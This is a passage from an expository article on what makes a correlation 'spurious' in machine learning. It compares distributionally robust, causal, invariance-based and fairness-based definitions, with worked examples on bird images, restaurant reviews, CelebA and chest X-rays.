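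max over Q of [min over θ of h(θ, Q)] ≤ min over θ of [max over Q of h(θ, Q)]

The two sides are equal if the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and if the set of models and the set of populations are both convex and compact (roughly, without gaps, and including their own boundaries). Convexity of the loss means that averaging the parameters of two models never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Under these conditions there is a saddle point, a pair (θ*, Q*) from which neither player gains by moving:

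max over Q of h(θ*, Q) = h(θ*, Q*) = min over θ of h(θ, Q*)

Q* is the worst population for the model θ* (left-hand equality), and θ* is the best possible model for Q* (right-hand equality).

Suppose the classifier in the bird example adds up one weight for each clue, and the developer trains it with log loss, which is convex in those weights. If r can be anything from 0 to 1, the model with the lowest worst-case loss gives the background no weight, and it is also the best model for r = 0.5. If r lies between 0.9 and 1, the model with the lowest worst-case loss gives the background a weight of 2.20, and it is also the best model for r = 0.9. A developer who chooses a range for r is in effect choosing the population in that range closest to r = 0.5.

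The developer can then train for that population by reweighting the data. To get from r = 0.95 to r = 0.5, the developer has to count each picture with the unusual background 19 times as much as a picture with the usual one.

This equivalence can fail for neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. A compromise value has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but no weighting of the two points makes it optimal. Minimizing the weighted loss always gives a value with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

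Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the worst-case problem directly. Giving every group equal weight is a common guess but can fail. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, sampling the groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Why no correlation survives every shift

A developer has to choose a target because no model works on every possible population. For any classifier, including the shape rule, there is a possible population in which every picture has a different label from the one the classifier gives, so its accuracy is zero. With two labels, a coin toss is right about half the time in every population, so it has a better worst case than any rule that uses the picture.

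By this standard, every correlation would be spurious. Bell and Wang reach the same conclusion by analogy with the 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, under which all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Of the 287 papers in their full survey, 126 (44%) explained spuriousness by whether a correlation generalises, but researchers rarely specified to which distributions. Some asked for robustness to "natural" shifts, but Bell and Wang note that a correlation may hold in photographs from another city and fail in those from another continent.

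Assumptions about the target are therefore unavoidable. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a useful assumption must be roughly true in real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to exploit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that a single model can hardly handle all reasonable shifts at once.

Christiansen and colleagues show that the assumptions sometimes have to be strong. If the target contains inputs outside the training range, the training data cannot determine the relationship there. One has to assume something about its form, for example that it continues in a straight line.

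The bird example also assumes that the two labels stay equally common. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a model that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms in the winter of 2021, when the disease was widespread. By the winter of 2024, the model would overestimate the chance of infection, even if the disease still caused the same symptoms. Replacing the old infection rate in the calculation with a current estimate corrects this, but again requires information about the target.

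### Relearning the background in each new place

Developers who can collect data from the target don't have to decide in advance whether to ignore the background. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* gives the example of a program that detects birds in forest photographs. Birds usually sit on branches, so a branch near the bottom of the picture suggests that a bird is present. This clue fails indoors, but if the program's users know that a picture comes from a forest, it makes sense to use both the branch and the beak, especially when leaves hide most of the bird. The text suggests learning the local clue from a few labelled pictures.

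*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to use an unstable feature in a new environment without labels from that environment. The method uses a stable feature, whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, to learn how the unstable feature relates to the label in the new one.

Suppose a developer takes the bird classifier to a place where r is 0.1, but doesn't know this. Shape supplies provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, for the new pictures. Only 10% of the pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds. Shape marks 85% of these as waterbirds, along with 15% of the landbirds, so 22% of the pictures get the pseudo-label "waterbird". To correct for the errors, let ε₁ and ε₀ be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on waterbirds and landbirds, both 0.85 here:

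true share = (share of pseudo-labels + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.10

The background therefore gets a weight of −2.20, which outweighs the 1.73 for shape. The classifier now reads the background in reverse and is right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for shape alone and 10% for the original background rule. (Eastwood and colleagues draw the pseudo-labels at random from the stable model's probabilities, which changes ε₀ and ε₁ but not the reasoning.)

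The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled data, the method finds the best possible classifier for the new population. The proof assumes that the stable feature really is stable, that it carries some information about the label, and that the two features are independent among examples with the same label. The method works even if the stable feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but it then needs more data.

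The main test used ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. On a test population where colour was misleading, standard training reached 27.9% accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all training populations, reached 69.7%. The new method scored 70.6% before adapting to the test population and 88.1% afterwards, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled data from that population.

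Group DRO scored only 29.0%. Its groups were presumably the training populations themselves, and no mixture of those would make colour misleading.

The researchers also varied how often colour matched the label:

| Colour matches label | Standard training | IRM | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
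| 30% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 98.9% |

Standard training and IRM perform equally well at a rate of about 70%, roughly where colour and shape are equally reliable. The adapted model does about as well as the better of the two methods at every rate, and much better when colour is strongly misleading.

The gains were smaller on more realistic data. On PACS, where a model learns to recognise objects in three styles of picture (such as photographs and cartoons) and is tested on a fourth, the method beat standard training by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, the scores were nearly the same (90.3% and 90.2%).

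Adaptation also needs enough data from the new place. Kim and colleagues had only 56 unlabelled images for their Waterbirds target. They found that most existing adaptation methods generalised poorly across their benchmarks, and some did worse than standard training. Older methods often try to make the model's representations of training and target images similar overall, which can match backgrounds instead of birds.

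Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that, like earlier researchers, they chose settings for ColorMNIST by looking at performance on the test population. A developer with no labels from the target could not do this.

The developer also has to assume that shape is as reliable in the new place as it was in training. Suppose r is still 0.95 there, but shape indicates the wrong bird 85% of the time. Most of the pseudo-labels would then be wrong, the method would give the background a weight of −2.94, and the classifier would be right 5% of the time.

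## Definitions that appeal to causes, relevance or human judgement

Under the relative definition, calling a correlation spurious requires naming a target first. Several published definitions mention no target and refer only to the data or to what causes the label. But applying any of them takes a further decision, which usually requires choosing a target.

### Treating every single-word correlation as spurious

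Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, noticed that researchers rarely explain what separates spurious correlations from legitimate ones. For tasks that require understanding language, they proposed that every correlation between the label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. With two labels, a dataset free of such correlations satisfies

P(label = 1 | feature i is present) = 0.5, for every feature i

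They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. They argue that meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" usually expresses praise, but it also occurs in sarcasm and after "not", so a competent reader would not judge a film review by that word alone.

Very slight selection is enough to break the condition. Suppose someone collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source but throws away a fraction r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive reviews among them is

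1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Among 100 reviews with the word, that is indistinguishable from chance. Among 10,000, it is more than five standard errors above 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the correlation easier to detect but does not remove it.

Gardner and colleagues looked for such correlations in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They tested all 28,000 words and found significant correlations for a very large number of them, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". A language model trained on SNLI had learned some of these associations. Given only one word, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

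The word "amazing" is also a hard case for the definition. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word is useful for classifying film reviews, but they call it a "red herring" if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. The first goal corresponds to a target of ordinary reviews, and the second to an artificial population in which no single word predicts the label, which is the target the definition assumes.

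Someone also has to decide what counts as a simple feature, a choice the paper calls "admittedly somewhat arbitrary". The phrase "not amazing" predicts a negative review much as "amazing" predicts a positive one. If phrases as well as single words must be uninformative, the same reasoning applies to ever longer phrases, until nothing in the text predicts the label.

Later work uses similar definitions. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label whenever the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability in the training data. By this definition, a bird's shape would be spurious, since it raises the probability of the matching label from 50% to 85%. The paper therefore needs a separate step to find which of these correlations a model relies on. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*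 (2022) compares several definitions from language research and says the term is "often not clearly and consistently defined".

### Changing a word to see whether the label changes

Causal definitions distinguish "amazing" from "pizza" because only "amazing" helps make a review positive. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI agents that store past experience, uses much the same causal definition as Simon.

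Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a requirement for models. Let Z be something that should not influence predictions, such as the type of food in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

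f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), for all values z and z′

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted rating. Eisenstein applies the same condition to the true label. A word's correlation with the label is then spurious if changing the word would never change the label.

The requirement can exclude useful information when Z affects the outcome indirectly. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a model predicts how many shoppers will find a product review helpful, and the developers don't want it to depend on whether the review is favourable. But very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A counterfactually invariant model has to ignore this extra detail, even if it would improve predictions in every population. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model therefore does not always have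 the best worst-case performance. Each analyst has to decide whether the indirect effect counts as spurious, which they call a "problem-specific judgement".

"Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations" had to specify how populations may differ before it could show that invariance helps in new ones. It let the non-causal association between the label and Z, an attribute that should not affect the prediction, vary across populations, but kept the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label fixed. The paper tested language models on Amazon reviews. In the training data, favourable reviews were mostly unhelpful and unfavourable ones mostly helpful, so favourability and helpfulness matched in only 30% of reviews. An ordinary model did worse than chance on a test population where they matched in 80%. Models trained with a penalty that encouraged invariance did much better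 there but somewhat worse on data like the training set.

The right penalty depends on the causal structure. Shoppers vote on a review after reading it, so the text affects the label. A film's star rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer then puts into words, so it calls for a different penalty. In one experiment, using the wrong penalty made models more sensitive to word changes.

### "Pizza", "delicious" and "isn't"

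Eisenstein's restaurant reviews show how far the single-word and causal definitions can differ. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label, yet "pizza" violates Gardner and colleagues' condition whenever α, the strength of the link between food and opinion, is not zero.

Eisenstein adds negation to construct the opposite case. A positive review has a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("is delicious") with probability β₊; otherwise, it has a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("isn't disappointing"). A negative review has a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("is disappointing") with probability β₋; otherwise, it has a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("isn't delicious").

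If both probabilities are 0.5, all four combinations are equally common, so "delicious" and "isn't" each appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones. Neither word predicts the label by itself, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" always reverses the label.

People rarely write like that. It is more natural for both probabilities to be 0.9, in which case 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive even though nobody has selected them in a biased way.

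| Word | Population | Share of reviews with this word that are positive | Does swapping the word change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" | α = 0.6 | 80% | No |
| "Delicious" | β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 | 90% | Yes |
| "Delicious" | β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 | 50% | Yes |

The correlations in the first two rows are spurious under Gardner and colleagues' definition. Only the "pizza" correlation is spurious under the causal definition, and Eisenstein thinks this is the kind to remove.

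Both definitions treat "isn't" and "delicious" alike, since either word can change the label and correlate with it. A researcher might still want a model to learn that "delicious" is favourable and "isn't" merely reverses what follows. Eisenstein says this preference needs a separate justification. He concludes that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without knowing the task and the language.

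Such knowledge is enough to establish that pizza does not make a review positive, but not whether a model should use the word. If only "the pizza" is legible in a review, guessing "positive" is right 80% of the time where α is 0.6, while a model that ignores the food is right half the time. Among diners with the opposite tastes, the same guess is right 20% of the time.

### Correlations that vary between environments

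*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) calls a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Its method, IRM, compares training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unstable clue. If the figure were 90% in both, the comparison would not reveal this. The result therefore depends on which environments the training data comes from.

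It also depends on which environments may come later. In a numerical example from the paper, x₁ is a cause of y, and x₂ is an effect of it:

x₁ = noise with variance σ²
y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²
x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. To predict y from x₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. To predict it from both variables, the best weights are

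1 / (σ² + 1) for x₁ and σ² / (σ² + 1) for x₂

The weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. Because they vary, the correlation with x₂ counts as spurious.

But they hardly vary. A model that takes its weights from the first environment has a mean squared error of 0.99 in the second, where the lowest possible error is 0.95. The invariant model, which uses only x₁, has an error of 20. Ignoring x₂ is worthwhile only if x₂ might behave in ways it did not in training.

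Arjovsky and colleagues want to guard against this. Their full set of environments includes one where x₂ is always a million, and they mention environments "where we switch off the Sun". They exclude changes to the average value of y given its causes, since arbitrary changes there would make prediction impossible. They also require the variance of y around that average to stay within a finite range. Under these rules, only the model that relies on x₁ alone has a finite worst-case error.

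The rules amount to choosing a very broad family of targets. A developer who expects σ² to stay between 10 and 20 and x₂ to work as before should choose a narrower family and use x₂.

### Necessary features and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, base their definition on two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** among examples with both the feature and the label, how often the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
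- **Probability of sufficiency:** among examples with neither, how often adding the feature would produce the label.

One causal definition of a feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A feature is therefore spurious to some degree unless adding it always produces the label.

This definition covers two very different kinds of feature. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but not sufficient. For example, if a sum "compounds to a hefty sum over time", the statement that it "will not grow" is a contradiction, and nobody could tell that without seeing "not". Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should treat the two kinds differently, so developers cannot decide what to do about a feature just from knowing that it is spurious.

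They also admit that the strict definition may make every feature of language spurious, because context can always change a word's effect. They suggest treating features with a high probability of sufficiency as non-spurious in practice, which requires someone to decide how high that probability must be.

*Probing the Probes* (2025), which examines methods for locating concepts inside neural networks, instead defines a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. This definition can conflict with that of Joshi and colleagues. The word "not" is spurious under their definition but can be non-spurious under the necessity test. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" is hardly spurious under their definition, because it is nearly sufficient for a positive review. It is spurious under the necessity test, because many reviews that contain it would stay positive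 without it.

Joshi and colleagues' definition also depends on a population, because it averages over the contexts in which a word might appear. Adding "not" to a one-line review such as "the soup was good" makes it negative, but adding it once to a two-page review usually doesn't. So the probability of sufficiency of "not" is high in a collection of short reviews and low in a collection of long ones.

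The choice of test examples made a similar difference in one of their experiments. Language models tend to predict that one sentence implies another if the two share most of their words. On pairs where this prediction is wrong, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from MultiNLI, the source of its training examples, but only 56.2% of the time when they came from HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. The gap between these 2022 scores may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

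### Do non-causal correlations break first?

A defender of causal definitions can accept that spuriousness depends on a family of target distributions and still deny that the choice of family is arbitrary. If non-causal correlations tend to break first, as in the argument Eisenstein reports, the causal structure indicates which targets to prepare for.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give this idea a precise form, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They write the distribution of a set of variables as a product of mechanisms, one for each variable:

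P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

According to the hypothesis, a small change in the distribution usually affects only a few of these factors. For example, Austria and Switzerland have weather stations at different altitudes, but the average temperature at a given altitude is about the same in both countries. So P(altitude) changes, while P(temperature | altitude) stays nearly constant. If we instead factor the distribution into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both factors change.

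The mechanism that determines where people keep and photograph cows and camels varies, while what a cow looks like stays much the same. The correlation between animal and background depends on that unstable mechanism, so a developer has a reason beyond personal preference to distrust the correlation.

People's reactions to a model can have the same effect. In another of Schölkopf and colleagues' examples, a lender predicts repayment from applicants' current debt and address. Applicants who want a better score can pay off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay the next loan, or move to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. If many move, address becomes a worse predictor.

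The hypothesis also helps researchers learn causal structure from data. If only a few mechanisms change between environments, the method in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) can recover the whole structure with high probability.

The evidence that causal features predict better in new domains is weak. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only features that influence the outcome with models that used all available features. They tested them on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The models with all features were more accurate in every task, in both familiar and new domains, and their accuracy did not fall more sharply in new domains. Causal learning methods did no better than ordinary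 models trained on the causal features. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causal.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relationship between several of the causal features and the outcome changed across domains, while some non-causal features remained stable. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold in these datasets. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help a developer who wants to use causal status to predict which features will be stable.

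Results for text are mixed. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) treated the words that people had marked as reasons for a label as stand-ins for causal features. In one comparison, replacing the other words with noise lowered accuracy on familiar data by about 10% and raised it on unfamiliar data by 1.5%. In another, accuracy fell by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on unfamiliar data.

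Even where the hypothesis is true, it doesn't specify which mechanism will change. Suppose the bird classifier is deployed on a foggy coast, where shape matches the label in only 60% of pictures instead of 85%. The birds keep to their usual habitats, so the background still matches the label in 95%. Only one mechanism has changed, as the hypothesis predicts, and it is the one that links the bird to its visible shape. A model that ignored the background would be 35 percentage points less accurate than one that relied on it.

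Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model may be incomplete until someone specifies the set of possible interventions. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) presents a method for survey data in which the modellers make this choice by setting a parameter that determines how likely each mechanism is to shift in a new domain, and they deliberately keep the expected probability small. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a way to find candidate correlations in a model without labels for them, but leaves users to make "a domain-informed judgment" about which are worth removing.

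Causal knowledge considerably narrows the choice of deployment distribution. It gives a developer good reason to ignore populations in which cows look like camels. But the developer still has to decide whether to prepare for new habitats, fog or both, and how large a change to allow for.

### What 287 papers mean by "spurious"

Bell and Wang surveyed how researchers make these decisions in practice. They searched Semantic Scholar, an academic database, and found 713 papers that mentioned "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", had at least one citation and were free to read. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Each researcher coded these 65 papers independently, then the two compared their interpretations and agreed on a set of categories. They applied the categories to the rest of the search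 results, which included another 222 relevant papers.

The result was four "pragmatic frames", or practical reasons for objecting to a correlation. A paper could use more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Frame | Which correlations a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
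| Harmfulness | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those a human would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| (Causal definition) | Those that reflect a causal relationship | 12 | 4% |

Papers on generalisability rarely specify which distributions they mean, and Bell and Wang found that the other frames also leave something unspecified. Relevance depends on the task, and often on the list of permitted answers. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a person holding a fish, labelled "tench". ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant.

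Human-likeness requires a stable account of how people perform the task, but psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. Human-likeness may also be undesirable, because many developers of medical AI want a system that outperforms doctors, and a system that relies only on the clues doctors use may not.

Bell and Wang's survey records the reasons that researchers gave in print, which may differ from the ones that guided their work. The search terms could also miss papers that discuss the same problem under names such as "dataset bias" or "group robustness". The main text does not report how often the two coders agreed. Bell and Wang developed their four frames on the first 65 papers, which may have made them more likely to see the same frames in the remaining 222, although they say they watched for others. The exact percentages are therefore less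 certain than the broad pattern, in which causal definitions are rare and each frame covers less than half of the papers.

### Gender and hair colour under the four frames

The frames can give conflicting answers about the same correlation, and even a single frame can give more than one. In CelebA, whether a hair-colour classifier should use gender depends on how one fills in the details:

| Frame | The correlation is spurious if… | It is not spurious if… |
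|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | men and women in the target are equally likely to be blond | the target resembles the official test set |
| Relevance | the task is to describe the hair that is visible | the task is to guess the likeliest colour in an unclear photograph |
| Harmfulness | any use of a sensitive attribute, or a higher error rate for blond men, counts as harm | only demeaning or stereotyped portrayals count as harm |
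| Human-likeness | people judge the colour from the hair alone | people also rely on what they expect of men and women |

Bell and Wang observe that researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but that a model using it is unlikely to cause significant representational harm (harm through how a system portrays a group). Unequal accuracy is a stronger objection, because models trained in the standard way are much less accurate on their worst CelebA group than on average.

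Two developers can agree on every fact about the photographs and still disagree about whether the correlation is spurious. One who cares only about accuracy on the official test set has good reason to keep gender as a clue, while one with a rule against using sensitive attributes has to remove it, even if that lowers average accuracy.

The stakes are higher in software that detects abusive posts. Bell and Wang point out that mentions of minority groups have a stable correlation with abuse because these groups receive a great deal of it. A model that uses this correlation may generalise well to new posts, but it may also flag a post as toxic merely because the writer mentions being gay.

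## When a fair predictor is also the most accurate one in an unbiased population

A researcher can object to a correlation because a model that relies on it will fail in other populations, or because relying on it is unfair. The first objection belongs to domain generalisation (training models for populations they have not seen) and the second to algorithmic fairness, but they often lead to nearly the same mathematics. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) compare the two fields' methods in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. Methods in both fields usually equalise some statistic across groups, or improve it for the group where it is worst. The groups are environments, such as hospitals, in domain generalisation and groups of people in fairness. The fairness criterion of equalised odds, for example, has a counterpart in domain generalisation methods that match a model's predictions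 across environments among examples with the same label.

Creager and colleagues observe that researchers in domain generalisation choose the statistic based on the properties of the test distribution, while researchers in algorithmic fairness choose it based on a notion of fairness suited to the context. A fairness researcher can therefore require equalised odds without specifying the population in which the model should be accurate. In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) adds that different definitions of fairness rest on different assumptions about when it is acceptable to treat people differently. He also notes that developers may have to give up some overall accuracy to get a model that doesn't rely on demographic information.

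In one experiment, Creager and colleagues expressed a fairness concern through their choice of test distribution. They used the Adult dataset, 48,842 American census records from 1994, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the original training data, 31% of non-Black men and 6% of Black women earn that much. They resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in training, and reversed these figures in the test set. A rule based only on sex would be right 94% of the time in training and 6% of the time in the test. Standard training reached 31.1% accuracy on the test set, and their own method reached 78.8%.

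Nobody expects to encounter the reversed population, which Creager and colleagues describe as a worst-case audit. They write that the correlations "should be considered 'spurious' to mitigate unequal treatment across groups", so a view about fairness determined the target population. They also warn that many kinds of discrimination involve more than errors on unseen populations, since the choice of what to predict can itself be unfair.

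In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) treat the two fields' aims as a single problem, with sensitive groups as the environments. They call gender-related features in CelebA spurious because a model that uses them could make many mistakes on test images of blond men and dark-haired women. That reason also depends on a population quite unlike the official test set.

### Varying only the link between sex and disease

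Makar and D'Amour show that equalised odds can also protect a model's accuracy when the population changes. In their X-ray example, pneumonia and sex both affect the image:

pneumonia → signs of pneumonia → X-ray ← sex

Pneumonia and sex are correlated, but neither causes the other. The "signs" are everything in the image that depends on pneumonia. Makar and D'Amour assume that these signs do not depend on the patient's sex and can be recovered from the image, although the exact rule for doing so is unknown.

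They then consider every target distribution of the form

P(pneumonia) × Pₜ(sex | pneumonia) × P(signs | pneumonia) × P(image | signs, sex)

Only the factor marked t differs between targets. In one target, nine out of ten pneumonia patients might be women, and in another only one in ten. The overall share of patients with pneumonia stays the same, as does the distribution of X-rays among, say, women with pneumonia. The family includes what Makar and D'Amour call the idealised distribution, in which sex and pneumonia are independent.

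If a model satisfies equalised odds in training, its average loss is the same on every target in this family. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the patients into four groups by sex and diagnosis. Each group has the same kinds of X-rays in every target, so the model's average loss L on each group is also the same.
2. The overall loss is a weighted average of the four group losses:

   P(ill) × [Pₜ(woman | ill) × L(ill women) + Pₜ(man | ill) × L(ill men)]
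   + P(healthy) × [Pₜ(woman | healthy) × L(healthy women) + Pₜ(man | healthy) × L(healthy men)]

3. Under equalised odds, ill women and ill men receive the same distribution of scores, so the model has the same loss on both. The same goes for healthy women and healthy men. The weights inside each bracket add up to 1, so the overall loss is

   P(ill) × L(ill) + P(healthy) × L(healthy)

The factor that varied between targets has dropped out.

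In the invented pneumonia example from earlier, suppose half of all patients are ill. Model A correctly classifies 90% of ill men and healthy women, but only 50% of ill women and healthy men. Model B, which satisfies equalised odds, correctly classifies 80% of each group. Let m be the share of men among the ill, and also the share of women among the healthy.

| m | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Men flagged by B | Women flagged by B |
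|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 80% | 77% | 23% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 26% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 54% | 80% | 26% | 74% |

Model B is safer if m could take any value, but a developer who knew m would stay above 75% would get fewer errors from model A.

A model can have a constant loss and still be inaccurate, as a coin toss does, which satisfies equalised odds but is right only half the time under every distribution. Makar and D'Amour therefore also identify the model with the lowest constant loss. It predicts the probability of pneumonia from the signs alone. In the idealised distribution, sex gives no information about pneumonia, so the rest of the image cannot improve this prediction. The model satisfies equalised odds because, among patients with the same diagnosis, the signs do not depend on sex.

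This model therefore also has the lowest worst-case loss across the family. Any other model has at least as high a loss on the idealised distribution, and the signs-only model's loss is no higher on the other distributions than it is there. So preparing for the whole family amounts to training for the idealised distribution, much as preparing for a range of backgrounds meant training for r = 0.5 in the bird example.

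The best model generally violates demographic parity. Ill patients get higher scores on average than healthy ones, so the sex with the higher rate of illness gets higher scores overall. In the table, model B flags men and women equally often only when m is 50%.

But if sex and pneumonia are correlated in the training distribution, the most accurate model on that distribution generally uses sex and violates equalised odds. Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that a model satisfying equalised odds must then be less accurate there than the best possible model.

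The results also depend on the causal diagram. For instance, a heart condition looks very different on a child's electrocardiogram than on an adult's, so the signs of disease would depend on age. If the input causes the label, as when risk factors cause heart disease, demographic parity can be compatible with the most robust predictor.

### Six populations from one collection of X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They selected 21,232 X-ray studies of patients who either clearly had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. For training, they left out many of the healthy women, so that women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and men 90% of the healthy ones. Overall, 30% of the patients were ill. These proportions imply that 79% of the women had pneumonia but only 5% of the men, so a guess based on sex alone would be right 90% of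 the time.

They then created six test populations in which this 90% match became 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and compared four neural networks. One had standard training. The other three had a penalty for differences between women and men in the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes from an image before giving an answer:

- The first penalty compared all women with all men, which encourages demographic parity.
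- The second compared women and men with the same diagnosis, which encourages equalised odds.
- The third compared all women with all men after reweighting the data to match the idealised distribution.

To reweight the data, the researchers multiplied each example's weight by

P(diagnosis) × P(sex) / P(diagnosis and sex)

With the training proportions, a man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times and a woman with pneumonia 0.38 times.

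The standard network did best on the population that matched the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. The network with the reweighted penalty did worse than the standard one on that population but better on the populations least like it. The network trained for demographic parity had learned to use sex in the opposite direction, which is one way to give women and men similar scores when far more of the women are ill.

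Surprisingly, the penalty designed for equalised odds worked less well than the reweighted one, and the network still relied somewhat on sex. Makar and D'Amour attribute this partly to small samples. At the training proportions, an average batch of 64 images would contain about 19 pneumonia patients, only two of them men, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Across the networks, smaller violations of equalised odds went with a smaller gap between the highest and lowest loss on the six populations. Demographic parity showed no such pattern. This agrees with the theory, but the six populations were all constructed from the same collection to differ only in the link between sex and diagnosis. The experiment therefore can't show whether real hospitals differ in this way. Another hospital might have different scanners or treat pneumonia at a later stage.

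### Predicting for a population without selection effects

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove a similar result for counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance applied to a sensitive attribute, so the prediction for a person must be the same as if their race or gender had been different.

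The theorem concerns data in which the label and the sensitive attribute correlate because of how people entered the dataset. In selection on the label, entry depends on the label and the attribute. For example, people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and people of higher socioeconomic status may be too. In selection on predictors, entry depends on the attribute and on other inputs to the model. For example, a bank may have repayment records only for its own customers, and whether someone becomes a customer may depend on both their finances and their sensitive attribute.

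Take the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest loss on such data. According to the theorem, no predictor of any kind, fair or unfair, has a lower loss on a target without selection effects, provided that one of two conditions holds:

1. The correlation comes from selection on the label, and each label is equally common in the training data and the target.
2. The correlation comes from selection on predictors.

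The theorem also assumes that the association between label and attribute is "purely spurious". This means that, once we know the attribute, only U, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect, carries information about the label.

A counterfactually fair predictor can use only U, so the best one predicts P(label | U) as estimated from the training data. In the target population, the attribute and everything it affects add no information about the label beyond U, so the best predictor of any kind is P(label | U) in that population. The two predictors are the same if selection does not change P(label | U).

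Under selection on predictors, it does, because U already contains all the relevant information about the label. Under selection on the label, Bayes' theorem gives

P(label | U) ∝ P(U | label) × P(label)

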